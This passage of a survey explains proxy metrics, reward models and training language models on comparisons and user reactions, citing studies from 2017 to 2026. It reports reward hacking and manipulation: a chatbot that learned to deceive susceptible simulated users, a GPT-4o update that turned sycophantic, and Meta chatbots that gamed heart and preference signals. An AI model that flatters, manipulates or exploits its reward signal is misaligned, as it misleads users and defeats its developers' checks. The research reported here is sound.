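The index therefore needs three strong assumptions: nothing unmeasured affects both the early signals and the outcome, the change affects the outcome only through those signals, and the relation in the old records holds in the new experiment. The conditions for determining only the sign of a treatment's effect are less strict, since they allow a direct effect that does no harm. Permanent changes are especially hard to evaluate with the index, because a new ranking formula keeps affecting users after the first week's signals have been collected.

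Many of the workshop's participants doubted that these assumptions hold on their platforms. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora. In that experiment, a range of methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations nevertheless reported that their indexes usually led to the same decisions as the long-term outcome, which can happen even when an index gets the size of an effect wrong, if the better version still scores higher.

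In practice, participants generally preferred a simpler measure called an autosurrogate, which is the early value of the long-term measure, such as active days in week one as a guide to active days in month six. They found it hard to improve on. It is also easier to explain, which matters because staff stop trusting a measure if nobody can tell them why it changed. It works less well for new products and for rare purchases such as holidays, where a week of data contains few bookings.

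### What past experiments add

Learning from earlier experiments can give the opposite answer to learning from users' records. Suppose a site has tested three changes. Autoplay raised minutes by 6% and lowered long-term activity by 1%, a clickbait filter cut minutes by 2% and raised activity by 1%, and a faster search page raised minutes by 1% and left activity unchanged. In each test, the people who watched most could still be the most likely to stay, even though the changes that added more minutes had worse effects on long-term activity. Medicine distinguishes these two relations as individual-level and trial-level surrogacy, and a company choosing between designs needs the relation across tests.

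Chance distorts the relation between proxy and outcome that appears when past effects on one are plotted against past effects on the other. Random assignment sometimes puts slightly more enthusiastic users into one arm, which then has more clicks and higher retention even if the new design does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by reshuffling users between the arms of old experiments. The reshuffled arms have no real effects, but the measured effects on the proxy and the outcome will still correlate.

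Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, found that for many proxies at Google, the errors in the two measured effects had a correlation of about 0.6. In their simulated illustration, the true effects on a proxy and on the outcome have a correlation of only 0.2. The sampling errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of

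(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53,

so a poor proxy looks respectable. Larger experiments reduce the problem, and analysts can also estimate the errors' correlation and subtract its contribution. A neater remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. Both halves have the same true effects, but their sampling errors are independent.

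Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true long-term effect. This works out as

r / √(1 + noise/signal),

where r is the correlation between the true effects, noise is the sampling variance of the proxy's measured effect, and signal is how much its true effects vary from one experiment to another. The noise shrinks in proportion to the number of users. The best proxy can therefore change with the size of the experiment, as in this invented example.

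| Proxy | r | Noise/signal in a small test | Quality, small test | Quality, test 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful but noisy | 0.9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Less faithful but precise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

As with the weights for ranking posts, precision can make up for faithfulness when data are scarce.

The researchers applied this to 307 A/B tests of a recommender at Google and combined three proxies, with weights that depended on each test's size. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy and 0.28 for an earlier method of combining them. This is an improvement, but 0.30 is still low. In their model, where effects are normally distributed around zero, the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. At 0.30 that is about 60%, not much better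 than chance, although many of the errors would be on changes whose true effects are too small to matter.

Learning weights from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are proxies, and few platforms have enough. The workshop's participants still preferred this method where feasible, but they thought a proxy learned from one class of experiments, such as changes to notifications, could be badly misleading for another, such as changes to ranking.

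### How often early results mislead

The most encouraging evidence comes from Netflix, where, according to Sigerson and colleagues, researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of cases they would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft also reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

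Netflix's 95% agreement is not directly comparable with the 60% implied by Google's figures. The 60% is based on the sign of every effect, however small. The 95% is based on launch decisions, which depend on whether an effect is statistically significant, so two inconclusive results count as agreement. Suppose that of 100 tests, 90 are inconclusive at both two weeks and two months, five are clearly positive at both, and five are inconclusive at two weeks but clearly positive at two months. The decisions agree in 95 tests, but the two-week results miss five of the ten improvements. The Netflix comparison also covers only two months, and it compares early behaviour with later behaviour on the same service.

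Participants agreed that sign reversals are rare and probably get too much attention for how often they occur. But they named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and the known cases follow a pattern.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked some users' feeds with fewer penalties for low quality, such as clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
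| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its results worse | Users put more effort into refining queries | Users came back less often |

In each case, users spent more time or effort on the worse product at first and less later. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong version, and in the Facebook case even a month was too short.

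The evidence about how often this happens is also biased. Teams usually end an experiment early if the first results are very good or very bad, so most long experiments test changes with modest effects. Few of them follow a change that looked harmful at first, as the YouTube filter and Facebook's notification policy did. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce.

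### Optimising a validated proxy

Even a proxy that has passed all these checks, with effects after a week that predicted effects after six months in hundreds of experiments, can become unreliable once a company tells its teams to raise it. One participant gave the example of activity on day 7, which may have predicted activity on day 60 across past experiments. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the added users would be returning because of the notification rather than for the reason that used to bring people back.

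More past experiments of the usual kind would not reveal this, because none of them tried it. The 95% at Netflix is a frequency among changes that its staff proposed, and they did not design most of those changes to exploit the gap between two-week and two-month results. A system that searches thousands of variants for the largest early gain will find such gaps more often. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for proxies in general also weakens as a system moves away from the behaviour that produced the correlation. To find out whether the relation still holds, the company has to keep running long experiments on the changes that optimisation selects.

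Even a perfect prediction of retention would not show whether retention reflects what users prefer. Platforms track it because it matters to their business. Continued visits are good evidence of preference if the user's reflective side decides whether to visit, as in the two-system model, but people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. At the end of a long experiment, a company could survey both arms to see whether the design that retained more users also left users more satisfied. The survey would have to include people who had stopped using the product, so it could not be run only inside the app.

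## Comparisons in language-model training, 2017–2026

Companies that train language models can show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, so they don't have to infer preferences from clicks or return visits. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many of these comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some companies have since trained chat assistants on live user reactions too. Most research on the method treats true preference as the utility behind a person's choices.

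The method came from work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave paid contractors a short description of a task and showed them pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, though it is hard to write a formula that scores backflips.

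Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare options instead of scoring them because people found comparisons easier in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning their preferences. Scores also depend on how strict the rater is. A strict rater might give two answers 4 and 5 where a lenient one gives them 7 and 8, but both would prefer the second. As with search clicks, comparing removes a distortion that affects both options equally.

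### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted chance that a person will choose one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The higher-reward response has a 50% chance when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Chess ratings work similarly: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Developers train a reward model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

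Adding the same amount c to the rewards of both answers multiplies every term in the fraction by e^c, which cancels, and c can differ between prompts. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't show whether those answers are all excellent or all useless, or whether a model handles medical questions better than requests for poems. A reward model still gives every answer a definite score, but the overall level of the scores for a prompt comes from how the network happens to generalise.

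Adding a constant to the reward at every moment doesn't affect a comparison between two clips of equal length, because the constant cancels. But it can affect how an agent plays a video game, since a positive constant rewards the agent for making the game last longer. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to choose the constant themselves, and shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero.

Multiplying the rewards changes the predictions. Doubling a difference of 1 raises the chance that the higher-scored response is chosen from 73% to 88%, so the fitted scores contain cardinal information even though each choice is only ordinal. But the differences measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If every rater slightly prefers A and always chooses it, the best-fitting difference is infinite. Large differences are also hard to estimate. A difference of 5 predicts that A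 wins 99.3% of the time and a difference of 9 predicts 99.99%, and a hundred comparisons would seldom distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make some mistakes however obvious the choice is.

### What training does with the distances

Suppose a language model is equally likely to give each of three answers to a prompt. One reward model scores the answers 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. Both rank the answers in the same order, but they can lead to different behaviour depending on how the developer uses the scores.

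Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. With four samples, each with a 1/3 chance of being the top answer, it returns that answer with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, whichever reward model it uses.

Developers more often change the language model itself, and subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model,

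where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If λ is 1, the top answer's probability becomes e²/(1 + e + e²) under the first reward model and e¹⁰/(1 + e + e¹⁰) under the second.

Another common approach, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the language model write a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes that answer's probability up or down. If the group contains each of the three answers once, the average under the second reward model is 3.67 and the standard deviation is 4.50, so the middle answer's advantage is (1 − 3.67)/4.50, or about −0.59.

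| Method | Result | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | Chance of the top answer | 80% | 80% |
| KL penalty of strength 1 | Chance of the top answer | 67% | 99.98% |
| Group-normalised advantages | Advantage of the middle answer | 0 | −0.59 |

The methods ignore different changes to the scores:

- Best-of-n ignores any strictly increasing change, even if the change differs from prompt to prompt.
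- Training with a KL penalty ignores an amount added to every answer to a prompt. Multiplying all scores by a positive number has the same effect as dividing λ by that number, and stretching the scale unevenly changes the result.
- Group-normalised advantages ignore any positive affine change, again prompt by prompt, but not other increasing changes.

Group normalisation therefore discards the scale of the reward model's scores. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2, so a prompt whose answers hardly differ can change the language model as much as one where the choice matters greatly. With either training method, a developer who collected only comparisons still relies on distances between scores, which the comparisons may have measured badly.

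### Strong preferences and slight ones

When several people supply the comparisons, a reward model has to combine them. If two users slightly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, A wins two votes to one even if B would do more good in total. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need it.

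Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that if developers compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. For any one user, this amounts to replacing her utility for an answer with the answer's percentile among all the answers, much as the quantile method did with watch time.

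An answer's Borda count depends on the other answers it is compared with. Suppose three users rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, but B gets the higher reward because everyone prefers it to C, which raises its overall win rate to 70%, compared with 60% for A. Without C in the data, A would get the higher reward. The three users who prefer A could also put it first by claiming to prefer C to B, so raters have an incentive to misreport.

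The fitted rewards generally still rank answers by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's utility, independently. The grant example violates this condition because income affects how users value one particular answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

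That result assumes that each person always picks the answer she prefers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes instead that people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and do so more often when the difference is small. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with her utilities multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably users pick the answer they prefer. In this example, two users slightly prefer A and the third strongly prefers B.

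| User | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A, β = 5 | Chance of choosing A, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (each) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.67 | 42% | 59% |

When β is 5, users 1 and 2 choose inconsistently enough for B to win, which is the better result by average utility. When β is 20, they choose more consistently and A wins. Noise in people's choices is useful here because it carries some information about how strongly they feel.

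When each user makes only one comparison, the results may not reveal which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, and there are many possible answers. A fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08, but every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so no method can pick out the special one. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's but moves the chance of winning only four times as far from 50%, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as the difference in utility grows.

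Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the one a method achieves its distortion. They prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. One method achieves this bound. Nash learning from human feedback skips the scores and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy the developer would allow. The proof encloses the Bradley–Terry curve between straight lines. If U is the average utility of the Nash policy and U* is that of the best allowed policy, the chance that the Nash policy wins against the best one is at most

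½ + β(U/4 − ℓU*), where ℓ = (1/β) × [1/(1 + e^−β) − ½].

Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time, U/4 is at least ℓU*, so U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ).

Ordinary reward models have weaker guarantees. Without a limit on how far the language model may move, their worst-case distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With a limit on KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Reward models can also misrank answers. Suppose 97% of users value answers a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. With β at 5, b beats c in 3.6% of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2%. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a, although a would beat b 71% of the time.

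This would do no harm if the language model could learn to give c, the best answer on average. But if it almost never gives c to begin with, the limit may prevent it from learning to. Maximising reward then moves it towards b, which has an average utility of 0.03, rather than a, which has 0.19. Nash learning avoids this because it directly takes account of how a does against b.

Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes, fits the same kind of score. In the worst case, the model at the top of such a ranking could be much less useful on average than one below it. But these worst-case examples are built to be difficult and don't show how much utility real training loses.

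One response is to record the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Their best version, which used the low end of each answer's range, did so for 13%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

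In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead fit several reward models together, so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the example with three users, two thirds of the reward models would score A higher and one third would score B higher. A developer could then train a language model on each reward model and offer both answers. This represents the minority's preference, but the shares still don't show that user 3 cares more.

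### Length and other biases that comparisons keep

Comparing answers does not remove raters' bias towards long ones, because length is a property of the answer, just as a misleading title is a property of a search result. Suppose raters choose as if every extra hundred words added 0.5 to an answer's reward. An answer with a quality of 1.3 then loses about 55% of comparisons with an answer that has a quality of 1 but is a hundred words longer. Asking more people does not change this rate. The reward model learns the sum of quality and the effect of length.

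A reward model can also learn a bias of this kind from raters who don't have it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a case in which longer answers are better throughout the training data. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and then reward answers far longer than any in that data. They report that optimised models produced very long answers when a short one would have been better.

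Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also go wrong when training moves the model too far from its starting point. Correcting for length changed how often the model's answers won at a given distance from that point, but it did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

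### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes as a language model is optimised for a learned score. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The "true reward" in these experiments is therefore the large model's score.

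True reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted the curves

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β (unrelated to the β above) depend on the reward model and its data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β. They fitted it on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

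Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and gave no more true reward at a given KL distance from the initial model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

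They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts that this adds βd log k to the true reward. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If training uses M comparisons and may move the language model by a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average true reward is at most

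σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula resembles the one for picking the best of N normal draws, which gains about σ√(2 log N). A KL budget of K allows roughly as much selection as picking from e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no information about the rest. The lower of these two limits determines the gain, so a developer should raise K only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this rule, more data improves the gain very slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means that if pM starts at 100, it has to reach roughly 800 million.

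Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve gains of this order using only the ranking of a set of answers. The gain itself is not ordinal, and they can express it in units of reward only because they assume that rewards are normally distributed, an assumption that fixes how far apart the ranks typically are.

To test the rule, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. For the smallest, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, almost as much, so for that model the experiment gives stronger evidence that growth is slow than that it follows the square root of log M. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M when the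 labels were free of noise. These labels also came from a model, and the rule has not yet been tested with human raters.

### Accurate rankings and useful rewards

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that this measure is coarse because it penalizes every misranking equally, even though some errors hardly affect training and others speed it up.

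Their explanation concerns where training moves probability. In a simplified model, each answer has a strength that determines its probability, and training changes the strength at the rate

the answer's probability × (its score − the current average score).

A likely answer with a fairly good score can therefore gain strength much faster than an unlikely one with the best score. Suppose a language model gives the best answer 1% of the time, a second answer 20% of the time and bad answers the other 79% of the time. The best answer scores 1 and the bad ones score −1. The table shows how fast the best and second answers gain strength at the start, for different values of the second answer's score.

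| Score of the second answer | Rate for the best answer | Rate for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| −0.9 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| −1 | 0.020 | −0.004 |

If the second answer's true reward is 0.8, an accurate reward model first pulls the language model towards that answer. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall there for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gives the second answer −1, the same score as the bad answers, ranks answers less accurately but leads the language model to the best answer sooner.

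Training can go wrong even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. If the second answer's true reward is −0.9 and the reward model scores it 0.8, the ranking is still perfect, but training may stall on that nearly worthless answer. A strictly increasing change in the scores can therefore be harmful here, although it would not affect best-of-n.

Training generally doesn't shift probability towards an answer that the reward model scores below the current average, so a small error in that score usually makes little difference. The same is true of errors in scoring answers that the language model almost never writes. A reward model's quality therefore depends partly on the language model being trained, and a ranking of reward models made without reference to that language model may not hold for it.

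Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust ranking accuracy, so that a misranking doesn't count if the wrongly preferred answer still scores below the language model's current average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using a separate reward model's score as the truth. The adjusted measure was usually better than the ordinary one at predicting which reward models would produce the largest gains. But its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

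They also tested whether partial credit helps when training a language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the model could learn only that one under partial credit but both under the stricter scheme. With some pairs, though, it learned both under partial credit and failed under the stricter scheme. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work.

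## User reactions as reward for chat assistants, 2024–2026

Users of a chat assistant react to its answers only when they choose to, by pressing a thumbs-up, adding a heart or continuing the conversation, whereas paid raters judge whatever a developer shows them. Users' reactions cost the company almost nothing and come from the people it wants to satisfy. But a user usually sees only one answer to each prompt, so a reaction is more like a click than a comparison between answers. Companies that train on reactions use them as a proxy for satisfaction, which they seldom measure separately.

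In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained a chatbot to earn good ratings from simulated users, played by language models, in settings such as emotional support and making bookings. The chatbot learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward manipulation, so the experiments show that a chatbot can learn to find such people, but not how common they are.

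### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure with real users, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users. The model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

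OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI said in an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

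Changes that each look harmless can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. The candid answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer wins by 0.06. In its account, OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is the company's judgement.

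Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said this one felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release checks included no test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

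The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted the same kind of reaction that the update had been trained to earn. Side-by-side choices might not have caught it either, since flattery in only one of the answers could sway the choice, as a misleading title could. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the update had not been trained on them. OpenAI now says that it will block releases on qualitative evidence even if the A/B tests look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its checks.

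In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A forum thread with almost the same name, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces the company's admission that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help if users tire of flattery, but less if they don't or if OpenAI measures that satisfaction by whether people come back.

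### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for a similar experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a "Love" reaction, a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point higher ratio of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjusting for how much people used the chatbot that day. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

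That evidence is at the individual level, like the evidence on extra heartbeats, so it doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. It also shows little about realistic changes. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so if the ratio means hearts per reply, 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate.

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million conversations in which they had raised the share with hearts to 10%. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts. The reward model's average score for each version on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. But the correlation only shows that the reward model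 predicts hearts. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing requests.

Next, they trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this score. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Version | Weights (helpfulness, safety, Love) | Hearts per million prompts | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
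|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller rise and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. The share that broke safety rules in offline tests rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in one case and 12.7% in the other.

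Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. Differences in score are more informative. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical answer from the aggressive version about 56% of the time.

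The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, it said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. A goodbye and a heart are both signs that a conversation went well, but saying goodbye earlier doesn't make it go well. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

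The live test measured the same reaction that training had optimised, so it can't show whether users were more satisfied. The reward model did keep predicting hearts under optimisation, since its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions, roughly in line with the rises in hearts. Han and colleagues did not report whether more people stayed. If the first-day pattern were causal and applied here, the extra 0.028 percentage points of hearts would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, too little for an ordinary test to detect.

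They found no complete fix for the goodbyes other than lowering the weight on hearts. They propose, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only in answers that already score high on helpfulness. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then earn nothing, as long as the helpfulness model scores it low.

### CharacterFlywheel and its twelfth version

Meta also runs chatbots that play characters, many of them created by users, on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, built between January 2024 and April 2025. The stated aim is engagement, measured by breadth, which is how regularly people engage at all, and depth, which is the average amount of engagement among those who do. Both measures are needed because depth alone could rise if lighter users stopped using the chatbots.

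The first seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024. Each of the other eight went through a seven-day A/B test against the model then in use, and seven raised both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. To check a new version, the researchers calculated its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model rated its reply above the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from conversations with staff and contractors. In the live test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model. Version 12 also used far more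 emojis, which the researchers then reduced.

They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, though elsewhere they give the limit as 70%. The three later versions followed this rule and raised engagement again, but one failure and three successes are too few to determine the threshold precisely. The rule also doesn't limit the total change across versions. A version that wins 60% of comparisons with its predecessor has a Bradley–Terry score 0.41 higher. Eight such steps add up to 3.2, which corresponds to a 96% win rate against the starting version.

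New data makes repeated steps safer. Before retraining, the preference models picked the preferred reply in a later batch of comparisons only 55–60% of the time when annotators had read existing conversations, and 50–55% when they had chatted with the character themselves. After retraining, the latest model was right 74% and 67% of the time, respectively, on the latest batch. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of older ones, also increased depth by 10.6% in an A/B test.

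The researchers also had models that predicted two user signals: whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and whether she would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both correlated well with the preference model. They gave similar win rates between versions and rose from version 7 to version 12. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided not to optimise them directly, for four reasons:

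- Feedback comes late. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the answer that follows, so the model learns to favour long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The researchers link this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the reply.
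- Reactions depend on how the conversation has gone so far, so the model pays too much attention to the mood of earlier turns.

The last two problems affect every reply to a prompt equally, so their direct effect cancels when training only compares replies to the same prompt. But a model that has learned to recognise romantic role-play may still have learned little about which reply is better. The first two problems favour particular replies, so they remain in the comparison. Nie and colleagues ended up using the two signals only to help choose example replies for the chatbot to imitate.

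Version 12 exposed a gap between the reward model and engagement. The A/B test could measure that gap but not the one between engagement and preference, because engagement was the final outcome. If depth had risen by 2.9%, the researchers would have counted version 12 as a success whether or not people were glad of the longer conversations. Some of their other results look more like improvements from a user's point of view. For example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, though this doesn't explain why people talked to the characters more.

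### Where sycophancy comes from

The GPT-4o episode suggests that user approval causes sycophancy. Researchers more commonly attribute sycophancy to annotators' comparisons, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Two papers from 2026 test that explanation using different methods.

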